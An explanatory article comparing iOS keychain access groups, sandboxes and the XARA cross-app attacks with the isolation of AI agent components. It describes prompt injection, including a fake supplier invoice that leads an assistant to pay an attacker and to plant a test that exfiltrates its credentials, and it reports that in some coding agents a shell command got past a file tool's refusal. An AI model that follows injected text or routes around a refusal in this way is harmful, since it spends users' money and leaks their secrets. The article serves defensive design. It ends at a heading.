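# iOS Keychain Isolation and the Isolation of AI Agent Components

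## What app isolation and AI agents have in common

The iOS keychain is the encrypted store where an iPhone keeps passwords, cryptographic keys and certificates for its apps. Each stored secret, together with the attributes that describe it, is a keychain item. By default, only the app that saved an item can read it, and the operating system enforces this by checking the app's signed identity. Apps from the same developer can share items through named access groups. But a buggy or malicious weather app cannot read a password saved by another developer's banking app, even though both run on the same phone for the same person.

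An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It may read mail, edit files, run commands or spend money, and it often holds secrets for several of these jobs at once. The parts of an agent usually have little of the separation that a phone puts between apps. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from the standard operating-systems textbooks. They found 11 intact and 65 missing, and most of the missing ones were protections. That gap is the starting point for the comparison with the keychain, which concerns whether the parts of an agent could be separated as a phone separates apps, and what that would achieve.

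### Processes and sandboxes

A process is a running program together with the memory the operating system has set aside for it, and it is the unit of isolation in Unix-like systems. The xv6 guide's *Process overview* explains how this isolation works in a small Unix-like system. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, keeps a separate page table for each process. When the program refers to a memory address, the hardware uses that table to find the physical memory behind it. The table does not include the private memory of other processes, so the program has no address by which to read it. To reach anything outside its own memory, such as a file, the program must make a system call, an instruction that raises the processor's privilege level and, in the same step, jumps to an entry point the kernel has fixed in advance. The program cannot choose where it enters the kernel,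 and the kernel can check the request before acting on it.

There is no such check within a process. All the code in a process, whether the developer wrote it or took it from a library, normally shares the same memory and makes system calls under the same identity. A piece of code's host process is the process it runs in and whose permissions it gets.

Process boundaries protect memory, but they do not by themselves protect files. A traditional desktop system decides whether a program can open a file based on which user started the program, not which program it is. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) explains that the principals, the parties to whom a system grants permissions, are users on a desktop but apps on a phone, where the system treats them as untrusted. A game installed on a desktop computer can therefore read its owner's financial records and photo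 library, an example given in O'Reilly's *Android Architecture*. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ransomware, which can encrypt every file its user could have edited without breaking the desktop's security rules, because it runs with that user's permissions.

Desktops were designed this way in an era when people were not downloading much untrusted code, according to lecture slides from Brown University. The lecture notes in MIT CSAIL's *Android security* give a reason that still holds, which is that common permissions make sharing easy. Any program can open any of the user's files, so people can pick whichever program suits the task. If the mail reader and the PDF viewer sit in separate virtual machines, as they do in some security-minded systems, somebody has to work out how to get an attachment from one to the other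 and how to get the completed form back. An agent whose parts have to pass each other documents will have the same problem.

Phones instead restrict each app separately. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app runs in a sandbox, meaning limits set by the operating system on the files, network and services that a process can use. Each app has its own home directory and can access information beyond its own only through services the system provides. Extra permissions take the form of entitlements, which are entries in the app's code signature that the app cannot change while running. Roesner and colleagues describe both Android and iOS as giving each app a different user ID, but according to Apple, all third-party iOS apps run as the same unprivileged user, called "mobile". Checking which user is making a request, as older desktop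 systems did, would therefore not distinguish one app from another on an iPhone, so the system has to rely on the app's own identity.

Each exception to a sandbox weakens it. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) describes an imaginary image editor on the Mac that starts with no access to anything outside its own container. It needs an exception, called an entitlement, for each further kind of access: one to open files that the user selects, another for the Pictures folder and a third for the camera. Some real apps have so many entitlements that they seem free to do almost anything. The Mac also falls between the two traditions, because Apple requires the sandbox for apps in its App Store but leaves it optional for apps distributed elsewhere.

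### Least privilege and ambient authority

The idea behind these restrictions dates back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. One of them is least privilege: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper mainly argues that a program with few privileges can do only limited harm when it goes wrong, and that there are fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. It adds that if a system can build "firewalls", least privilege provides a rationale for where to put them. For an agent, that suggests considering each part's job before deciding where the process boundaries go.

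Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, explains why the keychain denies access by default. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system start with no access and list the cases in which access is allowed. A mistake in that list tends to lock out somebody who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

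Desktop programs depart from least privilege by running with what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which it defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. When a Unix program opens a file, it names the file but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the identity the program runs under. With keys, the program would have to choose which permission to use. Without that choice, it can easily apply one person's permission to another person's request, a fault known as the confused deputy problem.

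Ambient authority is harmless as long as a program makes only the requests its user would want. This is hard to ensure for an agent, because its requests come from a model that reads text written by strangers.

### One turn of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program the agent can call to read data or to act, such as a calendar, a mail client or a command shell. The loop is ordinary software, here called the orchestrator. Pirch and colleagues call it the agent runtime, and it is part of what *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) calls the harness.

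Pirch and colleagues trace the loop with the example of a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The orchestrator first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next step. This is a list containing the agent's standing instructions, the session history, relevant notes from earlier sessions (such as the user's location), a description of each available tool and the user's message. The orchestrator passes the list to the model, adds the text it returns to the list and inspects that text. If the text has the form of a tool call, such as a query to a weather service with a place and a date range, the orchestrator extracts the arguments, runs the tool, adds the output to the list and calls the model again with the longer list. The next output might be a call to the spreadsheet tool, and the one after that a message that the job is done.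 The loop stops there, or at a fixed maximum number of steps, and the orchestrator sends the user the parts of the list meant for display.

The model itself never opens a file or a network connection. As Li and colleagues point out, a model is a function from a sequence of text to probabilities for what comes next, with no side effects. Its effects depend on which requests the orchestrator will carry out, and with whose permissions. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues studied, the permissions are by default those of the person who started the program. Some individual tools check the model's requests. But in tests on three such agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), a file write that the file tool refused went through by way of the shell, because only the file tool made the check and the whole process had permission to write.

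Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages and emails all arrive in one context, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text mixed this way in all four agents they examined. Developers often add a warning to the standing instructions, but the warning is just more text in the same context, and later text can override it. The experiments by Li and colleagues do not measure how often a given model follows a given injection, but the surrounding software should be designed on the assumption that it can happen.

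Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Zhou and colleagues explain that such protocols make a model's interactions with outside services dependable by giving them a fixed, machine-readable format, whereas improvised interactions are brittle. Under MCP, a tool sits behind a server that lists the operations it offers and the arguments each one takes. The orchestrator shows this list to the model, sends the model's requests to the server in a standard form and receives the results. Li and colleagues compare the servers to device drivers, which people load into an operating system to extend what it can do. But a common message format is not a security boundary. A server that runs on the user's computer under the user's account has the same ambient authority as any other desktop program, and both its descriptions and its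 results become part of the model's context.

### An assistant with three credentials

A freelance programmer might run an assistant on a desktop computer to read and answer her mail, edit the code repository she maintains for a client, and pay her suppliers' invoices. In this example, the assistant has five parts and one credential for each job.

| Part | What it does | Credential its job requires |
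|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the context and proposes the next action | None |
| Orchestrator | Assembles the context, calls the model, runs the tools | None |
| Mail tool | Fetches, searches and sends messages | Mailbox password |
| Repository tool | Changes code and runs the project's tests | Repository access token |
| Payment tool | Sends money to a named account | Payment key |

In the starting design, all five parts run in one process. The tools are functions in the orchestrator's program, which also loads the model. (In many real agents, the model runs on a provider's servers and only the code that calls it is local.) At start-up, the program reads the three credentials from a settings file and keeps them in memory. This design is simple and convenient, but it is far from least privilege because any code in the process can access all three credentials, even though two of the parts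 need none and the other three need only one each.

Suppose an attacker sends an email that looks like a message from a supplier, with an invoice attached and a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. The mail tool returns the message, the orchestrator adds it to the context, and the model proposes a payment to the new account, which the payment tool then makes. Every part has worked as its developer intended, but the attacker has the money without seeing the payment key.

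The text could also lead the model to search the mailbox for password-reset links and forward them, or to slip a hidden flaw into the client's code. The repository tool can do more damage, because running the project's tests means running whatever code is in the repository. If the model adds a test that sends the contents of the settings file to an outside address, the attacker gets copies of all three credentials, which keep working after the programmer notices something odd and shuts the assistant down.

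An attacker may not need to mislead the model. Suppose the mail tool uses a library to extract text from PDF attachments, and the library has a bug that lets a malformed file take control of it. The attacker's code then runs inside the assistant's process and can read the payment key from memory before the model has processed any of the message.

A common precaution is to put a single sandbox around the whole agent, and all five products that Li and colleagues surveyed support some form of this. Here, the sandbox could keep the attacker's code away from the programmer's tax records and family photographs. It would not separate the mailbox password from the payment key, because the assistant needs both, so both must be inside the sandbox.

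The alternative is to draw boundaries within the assistant, as iOS does between apps, and give each tool its own process and credential. The mailbox password would then be the only credential in the same process as the faulty PDF library. The false invoice is a harder case because the payment tool is meant to pay invoices, and a request based on a false invoice can look identical to one based on a real invoice.

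## How iOS decides which app can read a keychain item

iOS gives each keychain item the name of one access group, and any app that belongs to the group can read the item. Apple's *kSecAttrAccessGroup*, the reference page for the attribute that holds the name, describes it as the item's "one and only access group". By default, the group contains only the app that saved the item. The common description of the keychain, that only the app that created an item can read it, is therefore usually accurate, but iOS does not check which app created the item.

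A developer can put a second app in the group, and that app can then read items it did not create. An app can also lose access to its own items if it moves to another developer's team, because the name of its own group begins with a prefix that usually identifies the team and so changes with the move. In *App ID Prefix Change and Keychain Access*, Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, warns that this loss is likely unless the developer plans the move carefully.

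According to Apple's *Keychain items*, an item's attributes control access to it and let apps search for it. An iPhone keeps the items of all its apps in a single database. Apple's *Dataskydd genom nyckelring*, the Swedish edition of its guide to keychain data protection, describes two kinds of encryption key: one for the attributes in a table, and another for the secret in each row. The main processor keeps a copy of the attribute key so that searches are fast, but it has to go through the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, to get a secret. None of these keys belongs to a particular app. Instead, securityd, the background service that handles keychain requests, decides which items each app can read, and this keeps the weather app from reading the banking app's password.

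### How an app gets its groups

Apple assigns every development team a unique string, the team ID, and the developer chooses a bundle ID for each app, such as `com.example.AppOne`. When the developer builds and signs the app, Xcode, Apple's programming environment, joins the two into an app ID and writes it into the app's entitlements. According to Apple's *Sharing access to keychain items among a collection of apps*, no two apps have the same app ID, and the code signature protects the entitlement that contains it, so another app cannot claim the same ID. The app ID is also the name of the app's own access group.

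A developer whose apps need to share items lists further groups in the `keychain-access-groups` entitlement. Xcode puts the team ID in front of each name, so two developers who both choose `SharedItems` get different groups. A dishonest developer cannot just edit the prefix, because Apple enforces it through code signing and provisioning profiles, which are files from Apple that list the entitlements a developer's apps can have.

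Apps can also share items through app groups, which mainly let related apps share files and preferences and send each other messages. Since iOS 8, an app group's name has worked as a keychain access group name. Xcode does not add the team ID to these names, but it stops developers from adding a group to a provisioning profile if another team already uses that group name.

When an app calls the keychain, the system combines these entitlements into one list, with the keychain access groups first, then the app ID, then the app groups. The function that builds the list, in Apple's published source file *server_entitlement_helpers.c* (2017), reads the entitlements of the process that made the call. The app sends securityd a query but cannot send its own list of groups, so a malicious app can ask for the banking app's group by name but cannot make itself a member.

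Developers can misjudge which keychain items their own apps can access, because the entitlements file in an Xcode project is only one input to the signing process. In *Troubleshooting -34018 Keychain Errors*, Quinn (2019) recommends checking the entitlements in the finished app, since the system uses those.

### How securityd checks a request

An older published version of securityd's source code, Apple's *SecItemServer.c*, shows what happens when an app tries to read an item:

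1. securityd takes the caller's list of groups. If the list is empty, it returns an error.
2. If the query names a group, securityd looks for that name in the list. If it finds the name, it shortens the list to that one group. If it does not, it returns an error.
3. securityd searches the database for items that match the query and whose group is on the list.

A query that does not name a group covers all the groups the app belongs to. securityd checks updates and deletions in a similar way. If an update moves an item to another group, securityd also checks that the caller belongs to the new group. With few exceptions, an app in a group can read, change and delete every item in it.

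Membership in a keychain access group is a form of ambient authority, as Miller, Yee and Shapiro define it. When an app, or any library in its process, searches without naming a group, it uses all the app's memberships at once. iOS gives this authority to an app instead of a user, so there is less to misuse, but within the app it works much as it does on a desktop. Naming a group in each query helps a little, because the app then has to select which permission to use.

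If a caller's list contains the group `*`, securityd lets it use any group. The rules on prefixes should keep third-party developers from getting this entry, but securityd uses it on their behalf. For example, a shopping app may want to save the password for its website among Safari's passwords. The app does not belong to Safari's group, so securityd checks that the user has turned on autofill and that the app's entitlements include the website's domain, then makes the change with the wildcard. An agent with a service like securityd would have to trust it to the same degree, since a component that guards every credential can usually access them all.

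App Clips are small parts of apps that people can run without installing the whole app. Apple does not let them use shared groups. If an App Clip's list contains anything besides its own app ID and the group for items from hardware tokens such as smart cards, securityd refuses the request. App Clips also cannot add items that synchronize to the user's other devices.

### What a refusal reveals

An app that tries to save an item in a group it does not belong to gets the error `errSecMissingEntitlement`. According to Quinn, a read that names such a group has failed with the same error since iOS 13. The app still gets `errSecItemNotFound`, as if the item did not exist, when it leaves the group out of the query and the only matching item is in a group it cannot use. Apple's guide to sharing gives `errSecItemNotFound` as the result for reads in general, which is now only partly right.

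Apple's *KeychainEntitlementsTest.m* (2018) tests what happens when code lacks the entitlement to a keychain group. In one test, the code saves a password in a group, removes its own entitlement to that group, and then tries to read, update and delete the password without naming the group. All three attempts return `errSecItemNotFound`. When the code restores the entitlement, the password is still there. In another test, the code names a group for which it has no entitlement, and adding, reading, updating and deleting an item all return `errSecMissingEntitlement`.

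If the weather app searches for a password that belongs to the banking app, iOS returns `errSecItemNotFound` whether or not that password exists. The weather app can't tell from the result whether the phone's owner has an account at that bank. The existence of an item can be sensitive even if its contents stay secret, because a list of the services for which somebody has passwords could reveal their bank, their employer or a medical condition.

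The change in iOS 13 does not reveal whether an item exists. securityd compares the group's name with the caller's list before it searches the database, so the error depends only on the caller's entitlements. In Apple's test, code that reads from the forbidden group gets the same error before and after the item exists. Quinn prefers the newer behavior because it helps developers catch mistakes early. Under the old rule, a misspelled group name would have looked like a missing password.

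### Two apps and a shared group

Apple illustrates sharing with two apps from the same team, App One and App Two. At first, each app's list contains only its own app ID, so neither app can read the other's items. The developer then turns on keychain sharing and adds the group `com.example.SharedItems` to both apps. App One's list is now `com.example.SharedItems` followed by `com.example.AppOne`, and App Two's is `com.example.SharedItems` followed by `com.example.AppTwo`. The team ID at the start of each name is omitted here.

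| Item's access group | Can App One read it? | Can App Two read it? | Can another developer's app read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `com.example.AppOne` | Yes | No | No |
| `com.example.SharedItems` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `com.example.AppTwo` | No | Yes | No |

The developer can put a login token in the shared group so that a person who logs in to one app is also logged in to the other, while each app's other items remain private to that app. The user does not have to approve this sharing. Because an app can belong to many groups but an item to only one, the developer needs a separate group for each set of apps that should share something. For example, if App One also had to share a password with an App Three, putting all three apps in `SharedItems` would also let App Three read the login token.

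Apple's example then adds App One to an app group, `group.com.example.AppSuite`, which goes at the end of App One's list. App One can now share keychain items with the other apps in that group, but it also shares a file container with them. For a developer who only wants to share a password, a keychain access group is closer to least privilege.

A developer can add another app from the same team to App One's own group by listing App One's app ID in the other app's `keychain-access-groups` entitlement. This would not require a new version of App One. Apple's guide to sharing mentions this exception, but its reference page says that only the app that created an item in this group can access it, because no other app can be in the group. Apple's signing rules protect App One's items from other developers, but whether App Two can access them is up to the developer.

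### Saving an item without naming a group

When an app saves an item without naming a group, securityd puts it in the first group on the app's list. That is the app's own group unless the developer has turned on keychain sharing. Shared groups come first on the list, so the item then goes into the first shared group.

Suppose the first version of App One saves a bank password without naming a group, so the password goes into App One's own group. In the second version, the developer adds `SharedItems` so that the two apps can share a login token, but doesn't change the code that saves bank passwords. That code now saves each new bank password in `SharedItems`, where App Two can read it. No call fails, and the user sees no prompt. The developer is unlikely to notice the change by testing App One, because a search that doesn't name a group covers both App One's own group and `SharedItems`.

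This is a weak point in a system that otherwise follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If a developer forgets to name a group, another app can read the item, and no one reports the mistake because no one is denied access. If the three tools in the programmer's assistant were apps from one developer and shared a group for a harmless setting, the payment tool could store its key in that group by the same mistake, and the mail tool could then read it.

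In *SecItem*, Quinn explains how the same rule can cause apps to lose items. In one example, the first version of an app has only its own group, and the second adds `groupA` and `groupB`, which makes `groupA` the default. Different users now have items in different groups, depending on which version they launched first. If the third version drops `groupA`, it cannot reach the items that the second version saved there, even to move them to `groupB`. The developer has to keep `groupA` at the end of the list until the app has moved the items, and allow for users who skipped a version.

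One solution Quinn suggests is to put the app's own ID first in the keychain sharing list. The ID then appears twice, which is harmless, and the default stays private. The developer could also name a group every time the app saves an item, so the order of the list would not matter. App groups do not cause this problem. Apple's *Configuring keychain sharing* explains that an app group can never be the default because the app ID always comes before it.

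Leaving out the group can also cause problems when an app reads or deletes items. By default, a read returns at most one match, which can come from any of the app's groups. If an attacker took control of App Two, they could save an item in `SharedItems` that matches one of App One's searches, and App One might read that item instead of its own. A deletion removes every match unless the code sets a limit, so App One could delete a login that App Two still needs.

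### Device locks, biometrics and keys that apps cannot copy

Access groups determine which apps can use a keychain item, and separate conditions on the item determine when they can use it. The most common condition is whether the phone is locked. By default, the key needed to decrypt an item is available only while the phone is unlocked. A developer can instead make the item available from the first time the user unlocks the phone until it restarts, which suits apps that work in the background. Apple uses this setting for mail accounts and Wi-Fi passwords, and the stricter default for Safari passwords. Another setting works only on a phone with a passcode. It keeps items out of backups and does not sync them to other devices. If the user removes the passcode, the system discards the keys, so nobody can decrypt the items again.

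Encryption enforces these conditions directly, whereas the separation between apps depends on securityd checking a list. If a bug in securityd let one app request another's items, the attacker still could not decrypt many of them while the phone was locked, but encryption would not protect them on an unlocked phone.

If an app tries to read, add or update an item while the key is unavailable, it gets the error `errSecInteractionNotAllowed`. The app can still delete the item, because deleting does not require the key. Quinn regularly sees apps that try to read a password, assume after any failure that the password is bad, delete it and start again. If iOS runs such an app in the background while the phone is locked, the app deletes a good password.

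A developer can also require the user to be present. The phone then requires Face ID, Touch ID or the passcode before it releases the item. The developer can add the condition that the enrolled faces or fingerprints have not changed since the app saved the item, which prevents somebody from adding their own fingerprint to get at it. The Secure Enclave checks these conditions. The developer sets them when the app saves the item, and the app cannot change them with a later update.

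These checks do not limit what an app does with a password after reading it. If the user approves a request from an app that an attacker controls, the attacker can copy the password and use it from another computer. Cryptographic keys can have stronger protection, because an app can have a private key that only the Secure Enclave can use. The app sends the Secure Enclave data to sign and gets back the signature, but never receives the key.

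Apple's documentation used to imply that the Secure Enclave stored such keys, and Quinn has had to correct this. The keys are in the same database as every other keychain item, but the system encrypts them so that only that device's Secure Enclave can use them. They would not work if the database were copied to another phone. As Quinn understands it, erasing the phone also makes the keys permanently useless, because it destroys material the Secure Enclave needs to use them.

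An attacker who controls the app can still request signatures while they control it, subject to any biometric check, but they cannot copy the key and keep using it after the user deletes the app. Ordinary passwords and many access tokens cannot be protected this way, because the service expects to receive the secret itself, so some process must have it in readable form. Of the assistant's three credentials, the payment key is the best candidate for this protection, provided that the payment service accepts signatures from a type of key that the Secure Enclave supports.

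### The older Mac keychain

Macs have two kinds of keychain, which Apple's technical note *TN3137* calls the file-based keychain and the data protection keychain. The file-based keychain dates back to the Mac's original operating system and attaches an access control list to each item. The data protection keychain, which came to the Mac from iOS with iCloud Keychain in macOS 10.9, uses access groups instead.

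Apple's *Access Control Lists* describes how the older system decides whether an app can use a keychain item. Each entry in an item's list contains some operations and the apps trusted to perform them. Suppose a program tries to sign a document with a private key. The system looks in the key's list for an entry that includes signing and denies the request if there is none. If there is one and the program is among its trusted apps, the system allows the signing. If the program is not among them, the system prompts the user to choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow. Always Allow adds the program to the trusted apps, so the user isn't prompted again.

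| | File-based keychain | Data protection keychain |
|---|---|---|
| What the system compares | The app and the operation with the item's list | The app's groups with the item's group |
| Who can give another app access | The user, by answering a prompt | The developer, by changing entitlements |
| Can apps from different developers share an item? | Yes | No |
| What happens to an app without access | A refusal or a prompt | An error |

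In some ways, the file-based keychain is closer to least privilege. It can let an app perform one operation on an item but not others, and it can give an app access to a single item without giving it the rest of a group. Users can also let programs from different developers use the same credential, which is useful on a desktop, where people often use several programs for one job.

The user has to make these decisions and may not know enough to do so. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *explainer keychain basics* (2022), users cannot determine which of their apps the security system trusts. The prompt may also ask for the password that unlocks the keychain, so the user has to decide whether the prompt is genuine. The article advises users to click Deny if in doubt, or to lock the keychain in Apple's Keychain Access app, repeat the action and watch whether the keychain unlocks as it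 should. Few people are likely to do this in the middle of their work, and a hasty click on Always Allow has a lasting effect.

Apple recommends the data protection keychain for new software, but the older file-based keychain is still hard to avoid. The current programming interface works with both, and on a Mac it uses the file-based one unless the developer specifies otherwise. Background services that run outside a user's login session cannot use the data protection keychain. Command-line tools can, but only if the developer wraps them in an app-like bundle, because a bare program has nowhere to put the provisioning profile that authorizes its access groups. Many coding agents are command-line tools. If the programmer's assistant ran from a terminal on a Mac, storing its credentials in the keychain would not by itself give them the isolation they would have on an iPhone.

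### Why Apple uses access groups

Apple has given reasons for parts of this design. Apple's Mac manual page *securityd* (2018) explains that requests go through a separate service to enforce access controls and to keep private keys out of the memory of users' programs. The guide to sharing justifies access groups by explaining that someone who logs in to one of a developer's apps can then use the others without logging in again. In its comparison of the two Mac keychains, Apple prefers the newer one partly because it works the same way on all its platforms, supports newer features, and has rules that are "easier to understand and better aligned with current platform norms".

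Apple does not explain there why it lets developers make decisions that the older keychain left to users. A plausible reason is that developers know which apps need which items, while users facing a prompt often do not. Putting the decision in the code signature also settles it before the app runs, so an attacker who takes control of the app cannot persuade the user to extend its access to another group.

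Limiting sharing to one team also makes sense, although this too is an inference. The developer of App One can already obtain any password typed into it, for example by having the app send it to a server, so preventing App Two from reading the password would do little to stop a dishonest developer. It would help if the developer were honest but App Two had a bug, because an attacker who took control of App Two would not get App One's passwords. That may be why Apple separates even a developer's own apps by default but lets the developer make exceptions.

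The parts of an AI agent are often in this second position. One developer may have written the orchestrator and all the tools, and the danger comes from a bug such as the one in the mail tool's PDF library. iOS would enforce a separate group for each tool, but it would also enforce a setup that put every tool in every group, so the developer would still have to decide which parts need to share what.

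## Where Apple's app isolation has failed and how it has been extended

Xing, Bai and colleagues (2015) found several ways to get around the protections Apple uses to keep apps apart. *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* describes malicious apps they wrote that ran inside Apple's sandbox with few or no extra permissions, yet obtained passwords, login tokens and private notes belonging to other apps. Apple's reviewers approved all of the malicious apps for its app stores, and the researchers withdrew them immediately afterwards.

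Most of the attacks were on the Mac, whose operating system was then called OS X, and none broke the access groups of the iOS keychain. The main attack on iPhones intercepted secrets as one app sent them to another. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against OS X's app isolation and the way iOS apps exchange data than against iOS keychain access groups.

### How many apps were vulnerable

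The team downloaded 1,612 free apps from all 21 categories of the Mac App Store, taking every free app in the smaller categories and the top 100 in the rest. They also collected 200 popular iOS apps, 40 from each of five lists, such as Finance and Social Networking.

To test many apps, the researchers wrote a scanner that finds where an app's code obtains something other apps might also control, such as a keychain item, and where the code then uses it, for example to save a password. The scanner flags the app if the app never checks in between which other apps are involved. Scanning an app could take half an hour, and someone had to load each one by hand, so the researchers scanned only a random 200 of the 982 Mac apps that used URL schemes (links that open an app). They then examined 20 apps by hand for each kind of weakness.

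| What the apps used | Apps that used it | Apps flagged | Exploitable when checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac keychain | 198 of 1,612 | 198 of 198 | 18 of 20 |
| Mac app containers | 468 of 1,612 | 468 of 468 | 20 of 20 |
| NSConnection, a Mac message channel | 58 of 1,612 | 58 of 58 | 20 of 20 |
| URL schemes on the Mac | 982 of 1,612 | 132 of 200 | 20 of 20 |
| URL schemes on iOS | 138 of 200 | 106 of 138 | 20 of 20 |

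The paper reports that at least 88.6% of the scanned apps that used these features were vulnerable. That percentage excludes apps that did not use them. The scanner flagged 106 of the 200 iOS apps, or 53%. It may have missed other vulnerable apps because it could not follow links that an app put together while running.

The figures cover popular apps in 2015, so they are weak evidence of how common these mistakes are now. The container result depends less on which apps were sampled, because the flaw was in Apple's system and app developers could not have avoided it.

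### The Mac keychain and app containers

The keychain attack exploited the access lists of the Mac's older, file-based keychain:

1. The malicious app creates an item with the attributes that the victim app would use, such as the name of a service and the user's email address.
2. It puts both itself and the victim on the item's access list.
3. The victim looks for an existing item before saving a password, finds the planted one and treats it as its own.
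4. The victim saves the password there, and the malicious app reads it.

The system enforced the access list correctly, but the victim app wrongly assumed that it had created the item, as did Apple's sample code for developers. The attack worked even if the real item already existed. Any app could read the attributes of every item, and a second flaw let an app delete items it had no permission to read, so the attacker could replace the real item with a planted copy. The team used the attack to obtain an iCloud token and a Facebook password that Chrome had saved.

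Two of the 20 apps the team examined by hand escaped because they deleted their old item and created a new one each time they saved a password. Apple's documentation advised against this.

On iOS, an app cannot plant an item for another developer's app, because it cannot save anything in a group it does not belong to. The risk remains between apps that share a group. Xing and colleagues thought iOS was safer mainly because its apps were simple and rarely had to work with other developers' apps. They expected that to change as iOS apps became more complicated. The parts of an agent have to work together constantly, so an agent's developer cannot get the same safety just by leaving features out.

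The container attack relied on copying another app's bundle ID. A sandboxed Mac app keeps its files in a container, a folder named after the app's bundle ID. The Mac App Store rejected apps whose bundle ID was already taken, but it did not check this for the helper programs inside an app. The team gave one of their helpers the bundle ID of Evernote, a note-taking app. When the helper started, OS X gave it access to Evernote's container, and the team's app copied the user's notes and contacts. The attack would not have worked on iOS, which gives containers random names and stores app and helper containers separately.

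### Messages between apps

A URL scheme is the part of a link before the colon. An app can register a scheme so that links beginning with it open that app. For example, `yelp://` links open Yelp. When two apps registered the same scheme, OS X typically assigned it to the first app to register and iOS to the last, while Android prompted the user to choose.

Some apps used these links to send secrets. When someone logged in to Pinterest through Facebook, the Facebook app sent Pinterest a login token by opening a link with a scheme that Pinterest had registered. The team's app registered the same scheme and received the token. It then passed the token to Pinterest, so the login succeeded and the user had no reason to suspect anything. Keychain isolation could not have prevented this, because the Facebook app sent the token to the wrong app.

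iOS gave the Facebook app no way to find out which app would receive the link. Pinterest could have checked which app had sent it, but neither Pinterest nor any other app in the study did so.

The team found a similar weakness in the password manager 1Password. Its browser extension sent passwords to the main app through a network port on the same computer, but could not check which program was listening on that port. The team's app began listening before 1Password did and received the user's password at each website login. According to the paper, attacks of this kind also work on iOS and Windows.

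An operating system cannot solve this problem alone, because it cannot determine which app should own a scheme. Xing and colleagues recommend that the system's maker identify the checks that only apps can make, tell developers about them and provide the means to make them. They also suggest that app stores look for missing checks during review. An agent's developer has an easier job than Apple, because one person often writes the software at both ends of a channel and knows which tool should receive each message.

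### Apple's fixes

The team reported the keychain attack to Apple in October 2014, and Apple asked for six months to fix it. Apple first tried labeling iCloud items with a random nine-digit number instead of the user's email address, so that attackers could not predict the items' attributes. This did not help, because an attacker could read the number from the existing item.

After the paper came out in June 2015, Apple announced a server change that blocked apps with "sandbox configuration issues" from the Mac App Store, according to iPhone in Canada's *Here’s How Apple Has Responded to XARA Exploits*. Apple may have meant helpers with borrowed bundle IDs, but its statement includes no details.

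In iOS 9, released that September, Apple (2015) added a dialog that appears the first time a URL scheme is used. Apple called this a mitigation, but it is fairly weak because it relies on users noticing that the wrong app is about to open.

Apple's *About the security content of OS X El Capitan v10.11* describes better checks on the access lists of iCloud keychain items and credits the team with finding the problem. But Xing told Threatpost that the attack still worked on the login keychain, a separate store on the Mac. According to AppleInsider's *OS X El Capitan still exposed to vulnerabilities in Gatekeeper & Keychain*, Apple had told the team that solving the problem would require a major overhaul of the keychain. The newer data protection keychain has no access lists of this kind.

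The researchers also wrote a program for Mac users that monitors newly installed apps and changes to the keychain, and warns the user when two apps claim the same resource. In their tests, it caught the keychain, container and URL scheme attacks before they could do harm, but the NSConnection attacks only afterwards. They did not test it on the attack that used network ports.

### KeyRaider and jailbroken phones

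These attacks all worked while Apple's protections were switched on. Some iPhone owners remove some of these protections by jailbreaking their phones, which means using a flaw in iOS to run software Apple has not approved. In August 2015, the security company Palo Alto Networks and WeipTech, a group of Chinese iPhone enthusiasts, reported that malware called KeyRaider had stolen more than 225,000 Apple accounts from jailbroken phones.

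On jailbroken phones, the KeyRaider malware loaded its code into Apple's system processes. In one process, it read account names and passwords from the phone's traffic with the App Store. In another, it waited for the process to request a private key from the keychain and copied the key. The keychain's access groups did not prevent this because the process requesting the key was entitled to it. iOS would normally have kept KeyRaider's code out of that process, but jailbreaking had removed that protection.

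### Four causes of failure

These failures have four main causes, and each could also occur in the freelance programmer's assistant, even after she gives every tool its own process.

| Cause | Example on Apple's systems | Possible example in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | A helper with Evernote's bundle ID opens Evernote's container | An add-on registers under the payment tool's name and receives the payment key |
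| Wide sharing | A password goes into an item that a malicious app can also read | All three tools can read the settings file that holds the credentials |
| Weak channel | The Facebook app sends a token to whichever app has registered Pinterest's scheme | The orchestrator sends bank details to whichever program is listening on the payment tool's port |
| Lost enforcement | KeyRaider runs inside a process that is entitled to a private key | A test in the client's repository can edit the assistant's access rules |

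Some cases have more than one cause. The table lists the planted keychain item under wide sharing because the attack depended on an item that two developers' apps could use, but the victim also failed to check who had created the item. App One's mistake is a simpler case of wide sharing, in which a new shared group became the default for bank passwords without any action by an attacker.

The causes need different remedies. A name that nobody can forge, such as an app ID backed by a code signature, prevents the first kind of failure. Developers can limit wide sharing by using smaller groups, and they can strengthen a weak channel by letting the sender confirm who will receive a message. To preserve enforcement, they have to keep the software that makes the checks out of reach of the code it restricts.

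The false invoice does not fit any of the four, because the payment tool would still pay the attacker with every check in force.

### What changed in macOS 27

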